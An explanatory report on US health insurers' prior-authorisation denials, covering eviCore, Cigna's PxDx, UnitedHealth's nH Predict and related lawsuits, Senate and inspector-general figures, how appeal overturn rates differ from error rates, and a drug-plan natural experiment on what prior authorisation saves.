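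Arkansas requires companies to publish their denial rates. ProPublica found that eviCore had refused almost 20% of requests there since 2021, in full or in part, compared with about 7% across Medicare Advantage in 2022. Aetna's Illinois figures for eviCore also come to 20%. The comparison with Medicare Advantage is somewhat unfair to eviCore, because eviCore reviews the specialised, costly services that insurers most want to check, while the Medicare Advantage figure covers every kind of request.

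The company's general defence is that it uses current evidence to get patients the care they need and avoid unnecessary care, and that this also lowers premiums. It acknowledged using algorithms for some clinical programmes, but "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care". This is compatible with the former employees' account, because turning the dial only changes how many requests the algorithm approves.

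EviCore also said that the most common reason for a denial is that the doctor left out necessary information. This may well be true, in which case many requests are denied because of incomplete paperwork rather than the patient's medical condition. But a review company can also cause information to be missing. A lawsuit accused eviCore's largest competitor, now called Carelon, of setting its fax machines to receive only five to ten pages and then denying longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon settled for $13 million in 2022 without admitting fault.

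A few documents give some evidence on whether eviCore's decisions were correct. A 2018 federal audit of one of its clients, Health Care Service Corporation, found that 30 patients had received "inappropriate denials" because eviCore had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date. EviCore retrained its staff. Connecticut's insurance department found more than 77 violations in 196 files and fined eviCore $16,000, though a breach of the review rules does not necessarily mean the decision was wrong. In a 2023 academic study of eviCore's criteria for scanning the lower spine, two of the five experts who reviewed the criteria advised against using them at all.

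Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy and one of the few former reviewers to speak by name, said her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, often outside her specialty. That allowed at most four minutes for each. Cases such as that of Little John Cupp, who died after eviCore twice refused to approve a heart test, show how much can depend on one decision. These accounts don't show what share of eviCore's denials were wrongful, because even a count of thirty bad denials gives no rate without the total number examined.

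### The requests that disappeared in Vermont

Vermont's Medicaid programme used eviCore for years to review advanced scans, and slides from a 2019 meeting between the two became public through a records request. The slides show that the quarterly denial rate for heart imaging ranged from 6.1% to almost 15%. Doctors' radiology requests also fell by 16%, to 3,629, and their cardiology requests fell by 38% in a little over a year.

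Radiology requests fell 16% to 3,629, a drop of about 690. If eviCore had denied the remaining requests at 15%, its highest rate for heart imaging, it would have denied about 540. Deterring requests may therefore have prevented more scans than denying them did, although a change in enrolment or medical practice could explain part of the fall.

EviCore attributes declines in requests to the sentinel effect. One of its executives told a legislative hearing in Kansas that doctors make fewer inappropriate requests when they know someone is watching, and compared this to people behaving better when the sheriff comes to town. Cigna said doctors order fewer inappropriate services "because they are now aware of the latest clinical evidence". Doctors told ProPublica that such declines reflect how hard companies like eviCore are to fight, and that colleagues give up on legitimate requests.

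If eviCore's threshold stayed constant, these explanations predict different denial rates. If doctors had mainly dropped requests that broke the guidelines, the remaining requests should have been better, and eviCore should have denied a shrinking share of them. If the hassle had deterred good and bad requests equally, the denial rate should have stayed about the same. Vermont's rate went up and down, which fits either explanation because a company that can move its threshold can produce that pattern. The best evidence so far on the general question is Gandhi and Shi's study of Medicare's therapy limit, which supports the doctors' explanation because the paperwork there discouraged useful and useless care about equally.

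A spokesperson for Vermont's Medicaid agency said the state did not believe eviCore had made unsound recommendations, and credited the company with helping it make good decisions for both budgets and patients. The state nevertheless stopped requiring prior authorisation for advanced imaging and ended the contract.

### PxDx and the 1.2-second refusal

Cigna's PxDx software, named after the medical shorthand for "procedure" and "diagnosis", compares the two on a doctor's bill. If Cigna does not accept the diagnosis as a reason for the procedure, the software marks the bill for refusal and a company doctor signs off on it. For example, if a plan covers a vitamin D test for osteoporosis but not for tiredness, the software marks a bill that pairs the test with tiredness for refusal, whatever else is in the patient's record.

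A comparison like this needs only a list of accepted pairs, so PxDx may not be a trained model. It also isn't prior authorisation, because the patient has already had the test. It became a standard example of automated denial because of its speed. ProPublica, citing company documents, reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) dates those months to 2022.

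At that speed, 300,000 refusals take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 20,000 hours at Miller's four minutes a case. Nobody reads a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the figures are right, the insurer's doctors were approving the software's output in bulk. The refusals may still have been correct, because refusing a mismatched bill takes no medical judgment when the list is sound and the diagnosis code is right. But if the doctor's office picked the wrong code, or the record contains another, better reason for the test, the refusal is wrong and a few minutes of reading might have prevented it.

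Refusing a bill also has different economic effects from refusing a request. By the time Cigna refuses the bill, the laboratory has done the test and the patient has had any benefit from it. The refusal moves the cost from the plan to the patient or the doctor, and adds paperwork if they object. Society saves money only if doctors order fewer pointless tests afterwards.

The patients who sued Cigna say it misled them by stating in its policies that a medical director decides whether care was medically necessary. They allege that the directors played no real part. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse Cigna's physician reviewers of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the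 company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". A fixed matching rule is an algorithm in the ordinary computing sense, so Cigna is probably objecting to the word's association with artificial intelligence.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California has since narrowed the case, letting part of it go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025), the judge found that no plaintiff had alleged enough facts to support a claim for unpaid benefits, though they could try again. Three plaintiffs also lost their claims under California's unfair competition law and under another part of ERISA, the federal law on employer benefit plans. By August 2026 the *Joint Stipulation* (2026)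 named two plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. The two sides then had until February 2027 to finish arguing over whether the case can proceed as a class action, and they were jointly asking for more time.

### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

Many older patients are too weak to go home when they leave hospital, so they move to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. NaviHealth manages this stage of care for Medicare Advantage plans. It began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020.

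The naviHealth tool nH Predict compares a new patient with past ones. Its database holds about six million patients, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who became a critic of the industry. The fullest official description is a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The tool's report estimates the patient's length of stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and their risk of returning to hospital. It also lists where similar patients went afterwards. All the data come from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

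About 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients during their stays. They use the forecast to prepare for discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help set the date of the next coverage review. At that review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a NaviHealth medical director. Only these physicians, who number about 122, can refuse further coverage.

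UnitedHealth says the tool does not decide coverage. But the forecast can affect how soon someone asks whether coverage should end. A patient with a forecast of 12 days may face that question earlier and more often than an identical patient with a forecast of 20. UnitedHealth responds that coordinators use their own clinical judgment to set the schedule, and that Medicare's rules call for periodic assessments anyway.

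The dispute is mainly about how freely coordinators could use that judgment. The health news outlet STAT reported that naviHealth told staff to keep stays within 3% of the forecast and later tightened this to 1%. Potter says the 1% figure appears in naviHealth's internal documents as a target for 2023, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

For a forecast of 17 days, 3% is about 12 hours and 1% is about four. Facilities do not time discharges that precisely, so the target makes most sense as an average over many patients. A coordinator who let one patient stay five days past the forecast would then need others to leave a total of about five days before theirs. This harms nobody if the forecasts are right on average, because long and short stays cancel out. But the target, like a target denial rate, is set before anyone has examined the patients, and a coordinator whose patients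 happen to be sicker than those in the database can hit it only by ending some stays too soon.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026), filed by lawyers for patients and their families, alleges that UnitedHealth calls the outputs recommendations but in practice lets them dictate coverage, and that it disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from them. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies each paragraph containing these allegations, without elaborating.

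UnitedHealth's lawyers write in their February memorandum that naviHealth's physicians have "never relied" on nH Predict to deny care in prior authorisation. They cite Druga's declaration, but it is more limited. Druga swore, in the present tense, that naviHealth "does not use" the tool to deny care, and that only physicians refuse requests, applying Medicare's criteria. Druga also swore that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred a prior authorisation request to a physician. Physicians could have ignored the report every time, but Druga did not explain in the declaration why staff ran it when they made the referral.

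The plaintiffs' evidence of a pattern is weak. They list ten stays, by seven patients, in which coverage ended after roughly 8 to 19 days, and an eighth patient for whom UnitedHealth approved no post-acute care. They argue that these similarities suggest the tool was responsible. But lawyers chose these cases, and patients with similar injuries might have similar stays under any system. A better test would compare the tool's forecast for each patient with the date coverage ended. If refusals clustered on the forecast date across thousands of patients, whatever their condition, UnitedHealth's account would be hard to believe.

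### The Senate subcommittee's figures

The most detailed numbers come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. The three companies insure nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage. The report covers post-acute care, which is care after a hospital stay, whether in a skilled nursing facility, a rehabilitation hospital, a long-term acute care hospital for the most complex patients, or at home.

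In 2022 UnitedHealth and CVS each denied requests for post-acute care about three times as often as requests in general. Humana denied them more than 16 times as often, so its overall denial rate can't have been above about 6%. These ratios don't show that the denials were wrong, because care in a facility is expensive and some patients would do as well at home.

UnitedHealth's rate also rose quickly. The table shows it alongside events described in the subcommittee's report and the court papers. The 2019 rate is the one the plaintiffs cite from the subcommittee's report.

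| Year | Post-acute requests denied | What else was happening at UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | NaviHealth starts work for its plans in July |
| 2020 | 10.9% | A subsidiary buys naviHealth in May, early in the pandemic |
| 2021 | 16.3% | It tests a model for automatic authorisation and approves "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization" |
| 2022 | 22.7% | A presentation shows a coordinator using nH Predict to choose where a patient should go |

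The plaintiffs attribute the rise to nH Predict. The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities, the only setting where naviHealth uses the tool, supports them. It rose ninefold between 2019 and 2022, far more than the rate for post-acute care as a whole. The timing supports them less, because most of the increase came in 2021 and 2022, well after naviHealth had started, and by then UnitedHealth was introducing other software as well. The pandemic may also have held down the 2020 rate. Humana relaxed some of its requirements during the emergency, and if UnitedHealth did the same, part of the later rise was a return to normal.

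The documents on the other software show how hard it is to judge a model by its denial rate. An internal committee heard that tests of the automatic authorisation model had produced faster reviews and "an increase in adverse determination rate" (more denials). According to the minutes, the increase came from the model "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. Senate staff present this as a company accepting a tool that denies more requests. If the minutes are right, though, the model was catching requests that earlier reviewers should have refused. Finding out would require a new clinical review of the extra denials.

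The January 2022 presentation is more awkward for UnitedHealth because, in its sample patient journey, a coordinator completes nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. This is evidence that someone at the company described the tool as helping to choose the setting of care, not just to plan a discharge. It doesn't show that a physician ever refused a request because of the tool.

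In December 2022 a UnitedHealth working group explored using machine learning to predict which denials of post-acute care patients would appeal, and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to withdraw bad denials before they harmed patients, or to deny care to the patients least likely to appeal. The subcommittee's summary shows that the group discussed the idea, but it doesn't show that UnitedHealth built such a model or how it would have used one.

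CVS's denial rate stayed fairly stable, but the number of post-acute requests subject to prior authorisation rose by 57.5%. Enrolment grew by roughly 40% over the same period, so requests per member rose by about an eighth. Denials per member would have risen by a similar amount, and a regulator who watched only the denial rate would have missed the increase.

CVS's documents also contain the most explicit discussion of money. In a May 2019 presentation, CVS reported saving more than $660 million the previous year by denying Medicare Advantage requests for inpatient facilities, mostly from "denied admissions". CVS also tested a predictive model that it had built to "Maximize Approvals", and found that it threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought it should deny. CVS called these "mistake" approvals, though they were not necessarily wrong under Medicare's rules.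 They were ten times as common for post-acute care as for ordinary hospital admissions.

In April 2021, under pressure to cut costs, CVS introduced a program called Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. CVS first expected to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months it projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. A year later it shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". CVS made these estimates of averted spending for internal use, which makes them more credible than a sales pitch, but they don't subtract what patients lost.

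Humana's case shows that an insurer can raise its denial rate without a model. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed to reviewers how much such hospitals cost and suggested ways to explain denials to doctors. Humana had earlier changed its letter templates, and a lead medical director wrote that some of the changes would help the company "uphold a denial on appeal". Humana was also a naviHealth client, but naviHealth does not use nH Predict for this type of hospital, and Senate staff acknowledged that their evidence did not show how far Humana used predictive technology to deny requests. They considered the pattern at all three insurers troubling regardless of whether software or people had made the decisions.

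### Where the lawsuits stand

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. UnitedHealth accepts that his records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf and that it did not cover the care after its denial. It disputes that the nH Predict tool played any part in the denial. The widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint, and the rate counts only denials that patients appealed.

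In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the case because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. Both depend on a promise in UnitedHealth's plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. In June 2025 Tunheim refused to reconsider and confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents.

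The two sides then fought over evidence. UnitedHealth wanted to begin with the named patients alone, but Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split the case that way. In March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Elkins told the company to hand over:

- its policies on nursing-facility claims since January 2017, so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after nH Predict;
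- documents on how the tool works, what its developers wanted from it, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgment;
- any savings on post-acute care that UnitedHealth projected when it bought naviHealth;
- records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators, which should show whether the 1% target had consequences.

UnitedHealth may withhold nH Predict's source code, data and rules, and the medical guidelines behind it. Elkins deferred the main question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

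The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their plans because they would have paid less had they known about nH Predict. In August 2026, UnitedHealth Group asked in its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, by which courts generally refuse to award damages if doing so would mean second-guessing a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the company had known of their theory since 2023 and was raising the defence far too late. Elkins allowed the amendment on 1 September, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

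The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed on behalf of all affected members. Under its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the plaintiffs must ask for this by 31 December 2026, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Elkins told the parties in September to propose changes to the remaining dates, so both may be postponed. A similar suit over nH Predict, *Barrows v. Humana*, is in federal court in western Kentucky. According to an undated entry in the Georgetown Litigation Tracker, the two sides were still filing written arguments.

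A verdict in *Lokken* would not show what share of the denials were wrongful. Tunheim let the contract claims continue because a court can resolve them without deciding whether any patient needed more care. The verdict could depend on whether physicians made the decisions, as UnitedHealth had promised, rather than on whether the decisions were medically right. The overpayment theory doesn't require a finding on medical need either, because it is based on the value of the plan rather than the value of the refused care.

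The evidence needed to estimate what share of denials were wrongful probably exists. UnitedHealth told the court that it had offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of the members they hope to represent, and that the plaintiffs had not responded by February 2026. Independent clinicians could judge such a sample against Medicare's criteria, but neither side needs the resulting estimate to win the case.

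## What denial counts, appeals and audits say about wrongful denials

Insurers in US government programmes report how many requests they deny and how many of those denials they reverse on appeal. These figures don't show whether the denials were right. Checking that requires rereading the files, and the best attempt covers a single week in June 2019.

### How often insurers deny requests

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million (7.7%), up from 6.4% in 2023, according to figures compiled by the health policy research organisation KFF in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). About a quarter of the denials were partial.

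Denial rates are a poor way to compare insurers. UnitedHealth and Elevance each denied about 13 requests per 100 members, but UnitedHealth's denial rate was 12.8% and Elevance's was 4.2%, because Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth only 1.0. Humana also denied about 13 per 100 members. Centene was the outlier, with about 36. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for routine services that it always approves. If it exempts doctors with a good record, its rate goes up, because the remaining requests come from doctors who are denied more often.

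Traditional Medicare denied 22.9% of requests in 2024, a higher share than any of these insurers did. It required approval for only a short list of services, many of them prone to overuse, and received about two requests per 100 people.

A federal rule has since made more insurers publish their denial rates, starting with those for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) covers 14 large insurers. They denied 12% of non-urgent requests in Medicare Advantage, 14% in Medicaid managed care and 18% in individual plans sold through the federal marketplace. Rates for single insurers ranged from 2% in L.A. Care's Medicaid plan to 25% in Centene's marketplace plans. UnitedHealth denied 11% in Medicaid, 17% in Medicare Advantage and 21% in the marketplace.

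KFF's 12% for Medicare Advantage is an average weighted by members instead of requests, because insurers had to publish percentages but not counts. This gives more influence to insurers like UnitedHealth, which receive few requests per member and deny a large share of them, so the 12% doesn't mean that denials rose by half in a year. For example, if UnitedHealth and Elevance had equal membership, weighting their 2024 rates by members would give 8.5%, although together they would have denied only 6.4% of their requests. Some of the rise may still be real, since UnitedHealth's own rate went from 12.8% of all requests to 17% of non-urgent ones.

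### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Multiplying the share of denials that people appeal by the share of appeals that succeed gives the share of all denials that insurers are known to have reversed. The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), the US health department's watchdog, has published figures for two of the programmes in the table below. Its *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) covers 115 Medicaid managed care plans. For post-acute care, OIG collected data from 19 Medicare Advantage insurers for June 2024. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* gives the results for nursing facilities, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) reports them alongside those for two kinds of hospital.

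| Requests | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| – skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| – rehabilitation hospital, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| – long-term acute care hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2019 | 12.5% | 11% | 36% | 4% |
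| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The 80.7% reversal rate in the first row covers only the 11.5% of denials that someone appealed. If every reversal corrected an error and all the other denials were right, 9.3% of denials were wrongful, or about 380,000 in 2024. If all the unappealed denials were wrongful too, the share was 97.8%. Appeals data alone can't narrow that range, and the true share could be below 9.3%, because insurers also reverse some denials that were right when they made them.

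People choose which denials to appeal, and a doctor with a strong case has more reason to spend an hour on an appeal than one who half expected the refusal. The appeal may also supply a document that the first request lacked. In that case, the denial was correct based on the original file, even though the patient may have needed the care all along.

Insurers may also reverse denials to avoid outside review. A Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own denial must send the case to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's star rating, Medicare's quality score. KFF suggests that insurers expecting few appeals may prefer to concede them. Medicaid plans, which face no automatic outside review, reversed 36% of appealed denials in 2019, compared with 82% in Medicare Advantage. The HHS Office of Inspector General explains the gap differently, saying that the prospect of outside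 review makes insurers check their denials more carefully at the first appeal.

The overturn rate depends on what happens after the appeal as well as on the quality of the denials, so Medicaid's low rate doesn't show that its denials were better. In the 14 states that offered outside medical review, reviewers reversed 46% of the denials that reached them, but only 5% of the denials that plans had upheld on appeal went to outside review.

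The post-acute figures fit the idea that insurers concede cheaper cases. Denials of all three kinds of care are equally subject to independent review, yet insurers gave way on 95% of appeals over nursing facilities and on fewer than half of those over rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals. Traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a nursing-facility stay in 2023, $24,000 for a rehabilitation hospital and $43,000 for a long-term acute care hospital. The nursing-facility denials may also have been less justified. Price differences can't explain why overturn rates for rehabilitation hospitals ranged from 14% to 86% between insurers, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

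### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) in *Lokken* alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but that figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. According to BenefitsPRO (2023), the original complaint took it from appeals to federal administrative law judges, who reverse about 90% of the denials they hear. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* describes the figure as also including reversals by the insurer itself. Calculating an error rate for nH Predict would require comparing its forecasts with how long patients needed care, which appeals do not measure.

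The plaintiffs also claim that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, The Hospitalist reported. If both numbers were right, appeals would have reversed only 0.18% of denials, and the plaintiffs would have no evidence from appeals about the rest. But 0.2% is probably too low for these patients. Healthcare Dive attributes the figure to a KFF analysis of 2021 data, which appears to describe marketplace plans. In Medicare Advantage, people appealed 7.5% of prior authorisation denials in 2019.

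The 90% figure is believable as an overturn rate and may even be low. The HHS Office of Inspector General studied nursing-facility admission requests, half of which naviHealth handled. NaviHealth denied 14% of the requests it handled, and insurers reversed 97% of those denials when patients appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that its members appealed, according to Healthcare Dive.

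A company that weighed each appeal on its merits would be unlikely to grant 99.7% of them, so UnitedHealth was probably conceding them routinely. That makes the figure weaker evidence of medical error, but it doesn't reflect well on UnitedHealth, which was issuing denials it would not defend. Across the 19 insurers, patients did not appeal 82% of nursing-facility denials.

These figures also cover denials of admission, while much of *Lokken* concerns stays that UnitedHealth cut short. UnitedHealth says it never relied on nH Predict to refuse admission. The figures are therefore evidence about naviHealth's decisions, not about nH Predict. The inspector general's investigators said they could not tell from their data which denials were inappropriate. They now plan an in-depth review of a sample of post-acute case files, according to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF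 Care in Medicare Advantage*.

### Rereading the files

The agency that runs Medicare checks a sample of denials each year but doesn't calculate an error rate. The best available figure comes from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). The auditors randomly sampled 250 denials that 15 of the largest insurers, covering nearly 80% of people in Medicare Advantage, issued between 1 and 7 June 2019. They dropped three ineligible cases, leaving 247.

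Coding experts first compared each denial with the coverage rules. If the answer depended on medical need, a physician read the patient's records. When that physician thought the care was necessary, or wanted a second opinion, a panel of three physicians had to agree that it was. A coding expert then checked that the request also met the rules.

ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports that 33 of the 247 denials the auditors sampled were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. After weighting for how they drew the sample, the auditors estimated that 13.3% of denials were of such requests (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%).

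The procedure favoured the insurers, because one physician could confirm a denial but it took a panel to find one wrongful. However, the standard made a finding of wrongful denial more likely, because the auditors asked whether traditional Medicare would have covered the care, and in 2019 it was unclear how far private plans could add their own criteria. Some of the 33 denials may therefore have been allowed at the time. Since 2024, a rule has barred plans from being more restrictive than traditional Medicare, so most of the 33 would be harder to defend now.

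AHIP, the insurers' trade group, complained that the audit was misleading because insurers had approved 95% of requests in 2018. That approval rate is compatible with the audit's finding. If insurers deny 5% of requests and 13.3% of those denials are wrongful, they wrongfully deny about 0.7% of all requests.

Many of the errors came from insurers' extra criteria. One insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such limit, and the physicians found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. Another insurer would not approve an MRI of an injured hand without an X-ray first, although an X-ray may not show damage to ligaments and small muscles. Criteria like these are easy to write as if-then rules, and software would apply them to every patient, even when they are stricter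 than the coverage they are supposed to enforce.

Other insurers asked for documents they didn't need or already had. One refused a $3,674 request for Botox to treat incontinence, saying it lacked information on the patient's earlier use of the drug, although the records were in the file. A language model that reads attachments might prevent this kind of mistake.

The auditors also examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and found that 18.1% of them broke the rules. Staff had overlooked documents, or someone had programmed the claims system incorrectly. One insurer noticed a programming error only because the auditors asked about a single case, and by then the error may have affected 163 other claims.

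### The denials nobody appeals

The audit makes it possible to estimate how many wrongful denials patients never challenge. Insurers had reversed some of the wrongful denials within three months, and these made up 2.8% of all denials. Combining that with the appeal and overturn rates for 2019 gives the following picture of 1,000 denials:

| | Wrongful | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed and reversed | 28 | 34 | 62 |
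| Appealed and upheld | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Not appealed | 105 | 820 | 925 |
| **Total** | **133** | **867** | **1,000** |

This assumes that the 15 audited insurers resembled the rest of Medicare Advantage, and that insurers reversed wrongful denials only after an appeal, which was true of most reversals. The zero comes from the audit sample, in which insurers reversed every wrongful denial that someone appealed.

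On these numbers, 37% of the appealed denials were wrongful, although 82% were overturned. Among denials that nobody appealed, about 11% were wrongful. Patients and doctors appealed about 21% of the wrongful denials and 5% of the correct ones, so nearly four-fifths of the wrongful denials went unappealed. Treating the overturn rate as the error rate for all denials would overstate the wrongful share about sixfold, and counting only reversals would understate it by about half.

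The 2.8% comes from a few cases, and its confidence interval is 1.4% to 5.7%. The wrongful share of appealed denials could therefore be between about 19% and 76%. Even at the top of that range, if 13.3% of all denials were wrongful, more than half of the wrongful ones would not have been appealed.

### A yearly number

The auditors estimated that the 15 insurers made 1,631 wrongful denials in the sampled week, or 84,812 a year. That annual figure rises to about 215,000 for 2024 when it is extended to all insurers and adjusted for growth in membership from 22 million to 33 million and a rise in the denial rate from 5.7% to 7.7%. Applying the 13.3% wrongful-denial rate directly to the 4.1 million denials that KFF counted gives about 545,000, with a range of 365,000 to 790,000 from sampling error alone.

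The two estimates differ because the insurers listed far fewer denials for the auditors than their annual reports imply. Medicare Advantage insurers reported 1.5 million denials in 2018, so the 15 companies should have had roughly 23,000 a week, but they listed 12,452. The auditors had told them to leave out extras that traditional Medicare doesn't cover, such as gym memberships. The lower estimate is closer to the truth if those extras account for most of the gap, and the higher one is closer if the insurers left out ordinary denials too.

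If the share of denials that are wrongful has not changed since 2019, Medicare Advantage insurers make an estimated 200,000 to 550,000 wrongful denials a year, or one for every 60 to 165 members. That share may have fallen, because the 2024 rule targets the extra criteria that led to many of the errors. It may also have risen along with the denial rate, because when an insurer tightens its threshold, the added denials tend to be wrongful more often than the ones it already made. People also appeal more often than they did. If reversals of wrongful denials have increased at the same rate as appeals, about a third of wrongful denials are now corrected.

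Medicaid has no comparable estimate. The 115 plans in the 2023 study denied 2.2 million requests in 2019. Twelve of the plans refused more than a quarter of requests, and one Molina plan refused 41%. The HHS Office of Inspector General collected these counts and surveyed state officials, but did not review any files. Only 13 of the 37 states said they regularly checked whether a sample of denials was appropriate. Several of those had found wrongful denials, including refusals of drug therapy and of health screening for children. Applying Medicare's 13.3% to Medicaid would be a guess, because the patients and coverage rules are different. No prior authorisation data are public for self-funded employer plans, which cover most workers insured through their jobs.

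### What the files leave out

The auditors sampled only denials, so they could not find wrongful approvals or requests that doctors were deterred from making. Insurers approved about 19 requests for every one they denied in 2018. If 1% of those approvals broke the coverage rules, wrongful approvals would outnumber wrongful denials. The audit therefore can't show whether insurers were too strict or too lax overall, and an insurer could not use it to choose a threshold.

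These figures count a reversed denial as corrected, even though the patient's care was delayed. In post-acute care, the initial denial delayed the requested care by five to six days on average, and the patient usually spent that time in hospital. In the 2022 audit, a woman with endometrial cancer waited five weeks for a CT scan that her doctor needed to see how far the disease had spread. Insurers published a median response time of about one day for 2025, but it covers only the time to the first decision and so leaves out such delays.

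A $95 spinal injection also counts the same in the total as a stay in a rehabilitation hospital, for which Medicare paid an average of about $20,000 in 2018. Many files had no cost data, so the auditors could not estimate what the wrongful denials were worth to insurers or patients.

The auditors sorted errors by cause, such as an added criterion or an overlooked document, but not by whether a model had scored the request or chosen it for review. Their 13.3% rate therefore covers the insurers' whole process, software and staff together. It also can't be used to judge nH Predict at UnitedHealth, because naviHealth started work for the company's plans in July 2019, the month after the sampled week.

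## Natural experiments on what prior authorisation saves

To estimate how much care patients would have received without prior authorisation, which rereading denied files can't show, economists look for natural experiments. In these, chance or an accident of timing has exposed only one of two similar groups to the requirement. The best one comes from Medicare's drug benefit.

### A lottery between drug plans

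About 30% of people in Medicare receive the Low-Income Subsidy and pay almost nothing for any drug their plan covers. For them, plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover and which ones need prior authorisation. When a plan leaves the market or becomes too expensive for the subsidy, Medicare randomly reassigns members who have not chosen a plan themselves. About 91% of them stay in their new plan.

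The plan a member is randomly assigned can matter a lot. In New York in 2009, nine plans took subsidised members. Four covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor without restrictions, two required prior authorisation and three did not cover it.

Brot and colleagues used this lottery to analyse about 1.1 million person-years of data up to 2015. For each drug, region and year, they compared people Medicare had assigned to a plan that restricted the drug with people it had assigned to a plan that covered the drug without restriction. Before the draw, the two groups had the same average age, health and use of the drug. Plans that restrict a drug may also discourage its use in other ways, but allowing for this barely changed the results.

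Prior authorisation cut the share of people who took a drug by 26.9% and spending on it by 21.9%. About half of the patients who went without it took another drug in the same class, and the rest took none. The substitutes were much cheaper, so they offset only 13.5% of the savings.

Brot and colleagues suspect that many patients learn of the requirement at the pharmacy counter and never go back to their doctor. They cite an industry survey in which 83% of requests began only after the patient had reached the pharmacy. Patients with five or more chronic conditions replaced 79% of the use they gave up with a substitute, compared with 38% for patients with none. Use fell more among older and non-white patients.

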